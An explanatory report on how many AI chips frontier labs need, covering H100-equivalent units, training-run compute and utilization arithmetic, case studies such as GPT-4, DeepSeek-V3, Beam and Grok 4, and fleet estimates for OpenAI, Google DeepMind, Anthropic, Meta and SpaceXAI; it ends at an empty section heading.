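# How many AI chips a frontier lab needs: training runs, fleets and yearly additions

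## What does it mean to say that a lab needs a certain number of chips?

AI companies train and run their models on AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The few developers that make the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. There are several answers to how many chips such a lab needs, because both "chips" and "needs" can mean different things. For Meta, figures for a period of about a year range from 32,000 chips to the equivalent of more than two million.

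Forecasters ask how many chips a lab needs because computing power drives much of AI progress. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Users* (2026), describes growth in computing capacity for training and research as crucial to improving AI capabilities, so a forecast of chip supply is partly a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Investors ask because chips and computing time take 54% to 62% of all spending at the leading AI companies with known breakdowns, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Officials who administer export controls ask because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and whether the restrictions matter depends on how many chips a competitive lab would have to obtain.

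### Operations, speed and precision

An AI chip is specialized for multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in a neural network. It performs huge numbers of these operations at once. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies AI chips by circuits dedicated to this arithmetic, support for the short number formats common in AI training, and memory fast enough to keep the circuits supplied. The best-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

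The work in a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to do the arithmetic for Grok 4, and 100,000 of them would need about 29 days. Real runs take longer because no job keeps a chip at its peak throughout. The number of chips a lab needs therefore depends on utilization, which is the share of peak speed that becomes useful arithmetic, as well as on the total FLOP and the time available. A lab willing to wait twice as long can, in principle, use half as many chips.

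Peak speed also depends on the precision of the numbers a chip processes. A 16-bit number (16 zeros or ones) is more exact than an 8-bit number but takes more memory and more work to process. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

The H100's 1,979 trillion FLOP/s is its 8-bit speed, and its 16-bit speed is about half that. It is easy to mix up the two and get a chip count wrong by a factor of two. Pilz and colleagues give the 16-bit speed of Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Tennessee, as 2×10^20 FLOP/s in March 2025. Dividing that by the H100's 8-bit speed gives about 100,000 chips, but Colossus had 200,000.

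### The H100-equivalent

Labs use several kinds of chip, and a new chip may do the work of several old ones, so a count of chips is hard to interpret. Epoch AI, the source of many of the public estimates, therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, then multiplies the result by the number of chips.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip | Chips that make 1 million H100e |
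|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | about 5,000 | 2.53 | about 395,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | about 4,600 | 2.3 | about 435,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 0.66 | about 1,520,000 |

A million chips can thus mean 0.66 million H100e or 2.53 million, depending on whose chips they are.

Epoch AI chose 8-bit speed because major labs now use 8-bit numbers widely, for both training and inference (running a finished model). The ratio between two chips' speeds is usually about the same at 16 bits, because most chips run twice as fast when the numbers they process have half as many bits.

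Even the physical count needs care. The GB200 is named after a module with two GPUs and an ordinary processor, but the figure of 2.53 applies to each GPU. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a total of six million shipped GPUs from Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) points out that Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so the usual count would be three million.

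### What the unit leaves out

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls its unit "an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper". The conversion uses only arithmetic speed. It leaves out memory size, bandwidth (how fast data moves between the memory and the arithmetic circuits), the network that links chips together, and software quality.

Counting chips in H100e leaves out differences in memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100e because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists it with 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100, and over 40% more memory bandwidth.

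This can matter a great deal for inference. When a language model reads a prompt, the chip processes many words together, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast it can work. When the model writes its answer, it produces one small piece of text at a time, and the chip has to fetch much of the model from memory again for each piece, so bandwidth tends to be the limit. Memory size also matters, because the chips must hold the model and stored data about every conversation in progress.

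Chips with the same H100e rating can differ widely in output. The GB200 and the GB300, a successor with more memory, both count as 2.53 H100e. *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, compares racks of the two chips running a large DeepSeek model. The GB300 delivered up to 2.83 times the output of the GB200, although its specifications suggested 1.5 times at most. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to the GB300's extra memory, which let the rack run the model in a more efficient arrangement that did not fit on the older one. The 2.83 figure is a best case, not an estimate of the average difference.

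AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, make this worse. SemiAnalysis noted in August 2026 that their long sessions fill up memory and force chips to pass stored data to one another. In November, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. A count in H100e would have left out much of that growth.

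H100e can also overstate progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an earlier study, found that memory size and bandwidth doubled only about every four years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. On that trend, H100e would overstate how good newer chips are at inference.

H100e works better as a unit for training, where arithmetic makes up more of the work. Its main omission there is the network between chips. Chips in a training run must keep exchanging results, so 100,000 chips in one building are more useful for training than the same number spread over ten sites, although both come to the same total in H100e. H100e is therefore a reasonable measure of a lab's overall size but a poor one for close comparisons, since a lab with 10% more H100e than another may well have less usable capacity.

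### Which chips, and when?

A chip count can cover one training run or a lab's whole fleet. It can be the total on a given date or the number added over a year. It can also count the chips a lab owns or the chips it uses, and chips sold or chips running. Meta is a good example because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates nearly all of these numbers, though most of the estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 in either direction.

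The largest training run that Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s. It was for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model Meta never released. At the end of 2024, the fleet of Meta's AI lab, meaning the working chips it owned or rented, was equivalent to about 248,000 H100s (90% interval 124,000 to 480,000). The Behemoth run therefore used about an eighth of the fleet, though the share could be as low as 7% or as high as a quarter. Because a lab's fleet can be several times larger than its largest training run, the number of chips used to train a frontier model is not the number a frontier lab needs.

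By the end of 2025 the fleet had grown to about 996,000 H100e (606,000 to 1.64 million), roughly 750,000 more than a year earlier. When a fleet grows this fast, most of it is new, so the yearly additions and the total fleet are similar in size and easy to confuse. An estimate of chips per year, such as the figure of 25,000 made in 2023, has to be compared with the yearly additions rather than with the whole fleet.

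The same mistake is easy to make with growth rates. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* reports that the world's total computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The figures are compatible because the first describes the accumulated stock over a period that includes a surge of sales in 2023, and the second describes new sales after that surge.

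Additions in H100e also grow faster than additions in physical chips, because newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the combined computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled.

The number of chips a lab uses can differ from the number its company owns. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than twice what its AI lab used. Some of those chips were not yet running, and about half of the rest served Meta's main business, for example by choosing which posts and advertisements to show people. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so adding Google's chips to Anthropic's would count some of them twice. Epoch AI counts a chip as used if the lab can use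 it, even if it sits idle for part of the day.

Finally, the deployment lag is the time between a chip's sale and its first use in a data center, during which it has to be built into a server, shipped, installed and connected to power. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, once said installation took about three months, and had cut that to weeks by late 2025. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations for months. Epoch AI assumes a lag of about one quarter, with a range from half a quarter to two quarters, but admits that detailed evidence is lacking.

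When a fleet is growing fast, even a one-quarter lag between buying chips and running them makes sales figures well exceed working capacity. The lag would matter little in a fleet of constant size. Suppose a company's purchases triple its stock every year and each chip waits three months before it runs. The chips running today are then those the company had bought by three months ago, which is 3^(−1/4), or 76%, of what it has bought by now. With a six-month lag, the share would fall to 58%. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta at the end of 2025 is close to the three-month figure, with 74% of its chips running and a range of 62% to 91%.

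### Enough for what?

How many chips a lab "needs" depends on its goal, which may be to lead the field, to stay only some months behind the leaders, or to train one large model. These goals require very different numbers of chips, and much of the disagreement about chip numbers comes from people who have different goals in mind.

A lab leads if its models match or beat everyone else's. The number of chips this takes rises whenever rivals expand their fleets, so a lab has to keep adding chips to hold its place. The relevant numbers are the size of its fleet and how many chips it adds each year. The best evidence is how many chips the leading labs use, although this shows what was enough to lead and may well exceed the minimum. These labs also use their chips to serve paying customers.

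Staying some months behind costs less, and the saving depends on the number of months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. Epoch AI also names the leading Chinese labs as examples of developers that compete globally with fewer resources. A follower can learn from published methods and train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation.

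To train one large model, a lab needs enough chips to complete a given number of FLOP in a given time. The number of chips does not depend on what competitors have, and for a model of fixed size it falls as chips get faster. It covers only one successful run, and excludes the chips needed for the experiments used to work out how to train the model and for running the model afterwards.

The same supply of chips can be enough by one of these standards and too small by another. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 20 times what Meta used to train Behemoth, but less than 40% of what OpenAI alone probably had at the time, and no single lab had all the smuggled chips.

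## How many chips does one frontier training run occupy?

The number of chips one training run occupies is the easiest of these quantities to calculate when the developer discloses enough about the run. The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which would have occupied about 114,000 H100s for three months in 2025. The biggest runs of 2026 are probably larger, but their developers have not published figures, and the plausible range spans a factor of ten.

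### From arithmetic to chips

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters and learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network, so only the parameters in that part, called active parameters, count. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data would need 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

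The chips then have to supply that total:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Suppose a lab runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds. An H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion FLOP/s. If 40% of that becomes useful arithmetic, the run performs

100,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.40 × 7.776×10^6 ≈ 3.1×10^26 FLOP.

The number of chips a run needs is its total compute divided by what one chip contributes. Under the same conditions, one H100 contributes about 3.1×10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 325,000 H100s, though that number is sensitive to every assumption.

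| Conditions | H100s needed for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilization, 90 days | 325,000 |
| 16-bit, 40% utilization, 180 days | 163,000 |
| 16-bit, 20% utilization, 90 days | 650,000 |
| 8-bit, 40% utilization, 90 days | 162,000 |
| 8-bit, 20% utilization, 90 days | 325,000 |

Using 8-bit numbers doubles a chip's peak speed but does not reliably halve the number of chips a run needs, because the network between the chips gets no faster and developers usually keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. Meta used 8-bit numbers to train Llama 4 Behemoth and reported 390 trillion operations per second per GPU. That is 20% of the H100's 8-bit peak or 39% of its 16-bit peak, so a utilization figure is useless without the peak speed it refers to. A good 16-bit run achieves about the same speed. Other labs may have done better, but on this evidence an 8-bit run can need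 as many chips as a 16-bit one.

Longer runs save chips but delay the model. Meanwhile, rivals get newer chips and better methods, which a run already under way can't fully use. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions.

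A utilization of 40% is on the optimistic side. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining when estimating what two Chinese companies had spent. That range is lower than Epoch AI's usual one because the companies used H800s, which match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and connections.

### Runs with known chip counts

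According to outside estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip generation before the H100. OpenAI has never confirmed this. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 2.1×10^25 FLOP and grades the estimate as low-precision. At the A100's peak 16-bit speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, 25,000 chips would take 31 days to do that much arithmetic, so a run of about three months implies utilization of roughly 35%.

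GPT-4's training run occupied far more hardware than it used up. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware cost about $800 million to buy, while the value it lost during the run, plus the electricity, came to only about $40 million. A lab needs all the chips at once, but afterwards it still has them or can stop renting them.

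Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s and reported utilization of 38% to 43%. Epoch AI calculates from the model's parameters and training data that the run used 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which would take about 70 days at 40% utilization. Meta's Behemoth used twice as many chips. While Meta was still training it, Epoch AI made a preliminary estimate of 5.2×10^25 FLOP, which would take about 48 days at the speed Meta reported.

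The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3, its December 2024 model, took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, or 57 days on the 2,048 chips it used. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B.

By 2026 the leading labs had stopped publishing such details, and the best recent account comes from Reflection, a smaller company that develops open-weight models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, November 2026) describes the first of these, Beam, a mixture of experts with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days. That is 3.2 million GPU-hours and, at six operations per active parameter per token, 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

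| Run | Chips | Days | Chip-hours (millions) | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 25,000 A100s | about 90 | 54 | 2.1×10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,000 H100s | about 70 | 27 | 3.8×10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | 57 | 2.8 | 3.3×10^24 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025, unreleased) | 32,000 H100s | about 48 | 37 | 5.2×10^25 |
| Beam, pretraining (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | 21.9 | 3.2 | 3.3×10^24 |
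| Beam, RL (2026) | about 10,500 GB300s | about 28 | 7.1 | not disclosed |

The durations for GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Behemoth are inferred and could be off by some weeks.

### Why Beam needed three times the chips the formula suggests

Beam's pretraining took 16% more chip-hours than the DeepSeek-V3 run, though the two involved almost exactly the same amount of arithmetic. Beam ran on GB300s, which have more than twice the 16-bit peak speed of DeepSeek's H800s, so it should have needed fewer than half the chip-hours.

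Utilization accounts for the gap. DeepSeek's total works out to an average of 33% of the H800's 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did much of the work at 8-bit precision. Beam's total works out to 13% of the GB300's 16-bit peak. At 40% utilization, Reflection could have pretrained Beam in the same time with fewer than 2,000 GB300s instead of the 6,144 it used.

When training was going smoothly, the chips did useful arithmetic at 21% of their peak speed, probably partly because of the model's design. The model sends each token to only 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, and those experts are on different chips, which have to keep passing tokens to one another. Restarts lowered the average to 18%, because the system took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 103 recoveries in 21.9 days, and in 19 cases the system crashed again before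 it was back at full speed.

Finally, 77% of the time went into steps that contributed to the finished model. The rest went on detecting failures, reloading saved work and repeating steps lost in a crash, and for 1.7 days Reflection used the cluster for something else. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 14%, close to the 13% that follows from the totals. The share of productive time was low partly because of inexperience, and it rose to 92% for the last fifth of the run after a batch of fixes.

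It is hard to judge how common this is at the frontier. A lab with more practice would presumably lose less time to crashes, but Beam's 21% applies to smooth running, on current chips, with a type of model that is now widespread. An estimate that assumes 40% for a sparse model may well give only about half the number of chips needed.

Even the count of 6,144 excludes spare GPUs. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less important jobs until they were needed to replace failed ones. The run therefore reserved 96 racks containing 6,912 GPUs, 12.5% more than the official count.

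### Reinforcement learning takes more chips

Pretraining used to account for nearly all the computing in a final training run, but for Beam, Reflection used 2.2 times as many GPU-hours on reinforcement learning (RL) as on pretraining. After pretraining, it spent just under four days on an intermediate stage that taught the model to handle long documents. RL then took about four weeks on about 10,500 GB300s, or 7.1 million GPU-hours.

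The 7.1 million figure assumes that every chip was in use throughout. The number of chips varied during the campaign, so the true figure may be lower. If the average was three-quarters of the maximum, RL took 1.6 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining. Either way, the run occupied the most chips during RL. Beam may not be typical. Reflection believes this was among the largest RL runs by any developer of open models, and the leading closed labs have not disclosed comparable splits between pretraining and RL.

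RL needs so many chips because the model has to produce its own training material, whereas pretraining uses text that already exists. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, by writing out its reasoning and using software tools. An automatic check or another model then scores the attempt, and training makes successful behavior more likely. Beam made more than 100 million attempts in all, with up to 110,000 in progress at once.

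Most of the chips therefore run the model rather than train it. At full size, Reflection used 8,576 GPUs to generate attempts and 1,920 to train the model on them, so 82% of the chips were doing inference. The ratio of generating chips to training chips ranged from 3.9 to 5.4, depending on the tasks.

Generation uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity because memory bandwidth limits its speed. An attempt can also include long waits while a program runs. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 5% to 20% for RL in the main text of their article but 1% to 10% in its appendix, which shows how little people outside the labs know about it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no figure for RL, but it does show lower utilization on the training side with longer texts. In the intermediate stage, utilization was 13.7% with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with texts of up to 512,000.

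A stage of 10^26 FLOP that must finish in 30 days takes 130,000 H100s at 30% utilization and 780,000 at 5%. A lab that moves part of its training from pretraining to RL can therefore need many more chips for the same total FLOP. This makes total FLOP a worse guide to the number of chips than it was in 2023.

RL does make the chips easier to find, because they don't all have to be in one place. In pretraining, the chips must combine their results after each step before any can continue. Beam's pretraining took about 470,000 steps, or roughly one every three seconds. A slow connection anywhere would have held up all 6,144 chips.

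Chips that generate attempts only need a new copy of the model from time to time. Beam's kept generating while the other chips trained, so one long attempt could involve several versions of the model. A full copy of Beam in 16-bit numbers takes up about 934 gibibytes, which a link of 100 gigabits per second could carry to another site in about 80 seconds. The machines there could then copy it to one another. Longer delays have a drawback, since the model learns from attempts made by older versions of itself, but they don't stop the run. Failures are also less disruptive, because Reflection could replace a broken group of generating chips while the rest kept working.

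Beam is only partial evidence for spreading RL over many sites. Reflection used more than 20 clusters in four regions, but it used them to run the isolated environments where the model tested its programs, not to host the GPUs. Pretraining can also span more than one site. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters. But pretraining this way takes faster links and more careful engineering than RL does.

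### How fast training runs have grown

The computing power used in frontier training runs has grown by a factor of four to five a year. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla, 2024) found this rate among models published from 2010 to May 2024, whether it looked at notable models in general, the largest models of their time, language models, or the leading companies' best models. A 2022 analysis had found growth of about four times a year. Epoch AI recommended four to five times a year as the baseline for forecasts, before any allowance for bottlenecks.

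Later updates are slightly higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a growth rate of 4.6 times a year, and Epoch AI's September 2026 summary gives about five times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. These figures agree closely, but they aren't independent evidence because they all come from versions of one database.

The number of chips has grown much more slowly. Epoch AI broke down the growth since 2018, which it measured at 4.2 times a year, into three main parts:

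| Source of growth | Factor per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 |

The three factors multiply to 3.6 rather than 4.2 because some models lack data on at least one of them. Utilization improved by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had a usable figure. At these rates, the computation in a frontier run doubles about every six months and the number of physical chips about every 16 months. The hardware in one run, measured in H100e, grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

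Multiplying last year's chip count by five greatly overestimates this year's. The count has grown by only about 1.7 times a year, but that slower rate has depended on runs getting longer. If runs stop getting longer, the count will have to grow by about 2.6 times a year for training compute to keep growing at the same pace.

The evidence for this trend is good up to 2024 and much weaker since. Training compute is easy to calculate when a developer publishes either the model's parameter count and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and the training time. The leading closed labs publish neither. Epoch AI has filled some gaps by estimating compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose training compute is known. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to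 5. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure.

The benchmark method also fails for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, because their scores depend on computing done while answering as well as on training. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, therefore has no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The list gives 6.4×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, about a seventh of the 4.6×10^26 it gives for xAI's Grok 3. But its explanation of its guess for Claude Opus 4 puts GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 in the same generation. If the two were similar in scale, the benchmark estimate for GPT-4.5 is several times too low.

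GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5. Continuing the pattern of earlier GPT models would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI may have shifted computing power to RL, or it may have done less training in total. A trend line based on pretraining would show a slowdown in both cases, but only a reduction in total training would free any chips.

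### Grok 4 and after

In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 followed in July, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. If the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are both about right, the compute used in the largest known training run grew by a factor of 24 in 28 months, or 3.9 times a year, which is a little below the usual range.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. That is equivalent to running 114,000 chips for 90 days, or all 200,000 chips that Colossus had in March 2025 for 51 days. The estimate starts from what xAI disclosed about Grok 3 and adds assumptions about how far the company scaled up. Epoch AI says that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is significant, but it gives no range.

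The two figures for Grok 4 are also slightly hard to reconcile. Performing 5×10^26 FLOP in 246 million H100-hours requires 57% of the chip's 16-bit peak, which is higher than any run in the table above. It is 29% of the 8-bit peak, which would be good but believable. Either xAI did much of the work in 8 bits, or the run took more chip-hours or fewer FLOP than Epoch AI estimates. With ordinary 16-bit training at 40% utilization, the same 5×10^26 FLOP would have needed about 160,000 H100s for 90 days.

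No later run has a public estimate of similar quality. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, 14 months after the model's release. Given how many chips the labs had added, at least one had very likely done a larger run by then, and public estimates are missing mostly because of secrecy. In a July 2026 introduction to the subject, Epoch AI said only that companies use "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs to train a frontier model.

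If training compute keeps growing four to six times a year from Grok 4, the largest run would use between 3.6×10^27 and 6.3×10^27 FLOP by December 2026. A run in the middle of that range would occupy 1.6 million H100s, or about 630,000 GB200s, for 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization.

Any single site would struggle to host a run that large. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the Memphis data center of that name, one of the largest in the world, held about 1.11 million H100e in August 2026. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Anthropic and Cursor shared that capacity. A lab could still reach the trend with 8-bit training, a longer run or several sites, but the run would take up so much capacity that the trend is better treated as a ceiling than as a best guess.

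The low end assumes a run the size of Grok 4's. At 40% utilization, a 90-day run would then need 160,000 to 1.6 million H100e, or about 64,000 to 630,000 GB200s. A run of 10^27 FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would need about 130,000 GB200s. If utilization is close to Beam's 21%, these numbers nearly double.

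## How many chips do the leading labs use?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably had the computing capacity of 1.7 million H100s, spread across roughly 1.1 million physical GPUs. Google DeepMind's fleet was of similar size. Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had smaller fleets, though each probably exceeded the equivalent of half a million H100s. SpaceXAI has published most of its own chip counts. Outsiders have to estimate the other four labs' fleets from electrical power, spending or a parent company's purchases.

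Epoch AI released the most detailed set of estimates on 3 September 2026. For each lab, it ran a simulation that repeatedly sampled every uncertain input, then reported the median and the range containing the middle 90% of results.

| Lab | End of 2024, H100e (90% range) | End of 2025, H100e (90% range) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 4.5× |
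| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000 to 775,000) | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million) | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000 to 298,000) | 1.19 million (842,000 to 1.72 million) | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 (124,000 to 480,000) | 996,000 (606,000 to 1.64 million) | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 (171,000 to 237,000) | 635,000 (587,000 to 787,000) | 3.1× |

The medians for 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100e, probably less than half of the AI chips running worldwide at the time.

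OpenAI's median for 2025 is 10% above Google DeepMind's, a small gap given the uncertainty. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the ranges imply about a 60% chance that OpenAI had the larger fleet. The ranges themselves depend partly on Epoch AI's guesses about some of the inputs and how wrong each could be.

### OpenAI's fleet, from power to chips

OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it uses. The total was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, tripled to 0.6 GW over the next year, and had reached roughly 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. No other frontier lab has published such a series, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Converting these power figures into chip counts takes several steps.

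The 1.9 GW could refer to IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, or to facility power, which includes cooling. A facility typically draws 1.1 to 1.7 times as much as its computing equipment. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% probability that the figure is IT power, partly because technology companies usually quote IT power. If OpenAI meant facility power, its fleet could have been as small as about one million H100e. After small allowances for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's own total, the median estimate of IT power is 1.95 GW, with a range of 1.44 to 2.29 GW.

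OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so the mix of chips it added each year probably resembles what Nvidia had sold a few months earlier. On that assumption, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had 1.48 Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) for every newer Blackwell. A longer lag between sale and deployment would mean fewer Blackwells.

The server around each chip also draws power. Including the chips, an H100 server draws 1,275 watts per GPU and a GB200 rack draws 1,833. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the totals to 1,453 and 2,090 watts per GPU.

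We can use these numbers to convert megawatts to H100e. For every Blackwell there are 1.48 Hoppers, and together they draw 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 = 4,240 watts. They count as 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e. One megawatt therefore supports about 945 H100e, and 1,950 megawatts support about 1.84 million.

The published figure of 1.74 million is 6% lower, probably because the full model includes some old A100s and the GB300, which draws slightly more power than the GB200. Both reduce computing capacity per megawatt.

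The capacity that a given amount of power supports depends a good deal on the chip mix. With Hoppers alone, 1.95 GW would support 1.34 million H100e, and with GB200s alone, 2.36 million. The shift to newer chips is also why OpenAI's capacity grew faster than its power. In each of the two years to the end of 2025, its power roughly tripled while its capacity roughly quadrupled, starting from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023.

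### Checking the estimate against OpenAI's spending

Epoch AI also estimated the size of OpenAI's fleet from its spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. This requires estimating OpenAI's annual rate of spending at the end of each year, then dividing it by the price of renting one H100e for a year.

| Date | Power method, H100e | Spending method, H100e |
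|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) |

The spending and power methods give fleet estimates for 2025 that differ by only 6%. For 2024, the spending estimate is almost a third larger.

Rounding explains some of the difference, but far from all of it. OpenAI's 0.6 GW could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65 GW, an error of up to 8%, while the same 0.05 GW is less than 3% of 1.9 GW.

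The timing of the spending probably matters more. A smooth growth curve through the two yearly totals puts OpenAI's spending rate at about $10 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24 billion a year at the end of 2025. At those rates, the fleet sizes from the spending method imply rental prices of about $2.30 and $1.70 per H100e-hour. The two methods would agree for 2024 if OpenAI was spending only $7.7 billion a year at the end of that year and most of the increase came later in 2025.

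The rental price could also explain the gap. One-year rentals of an H100 cost around $3 an hour in 2023 and fell to a little over $2 during 2024. If OpenAI was still paying 2023 prices on older contracts, $10 billion a year would have rented about 390,000 H100e, almost exactly matching the power estimate. No public evidence shows what OpenAI paid.

Errors in timing and price could affect the 2025 estimate just as much, so the close match for that year may be partly luck. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions, which seems right. But the fleet appears to have grown 4.5 times in 2025 by the power method and only 3.2 times by the spending method.

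The spending data are more useful for deciding what OpenAI meant by 1.9 GW. If the figure referred to facility power and the fleet was only a little over a million H100e, OpenAI would have been paying about $2.60 per H100e-hour at the end of 2025, well above the contract prices of $1.30 to $1.60 that SemiAnalysis found in August 2025.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified, reportedly show $34 billion in costs. According to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Microsoft received close to half of that. The payments may have covered more than computing, which OpenAI also rented from other companies, so they support only the rough size of the $16.3 billion figure.

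Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. This is almost certainly OpenAI, which describes itself with the same phrase. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold chips equivalent to more than 13 million H100s, so OpenAI's estimated fleet would be about 13% of the total.

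### How many physical chips is that?

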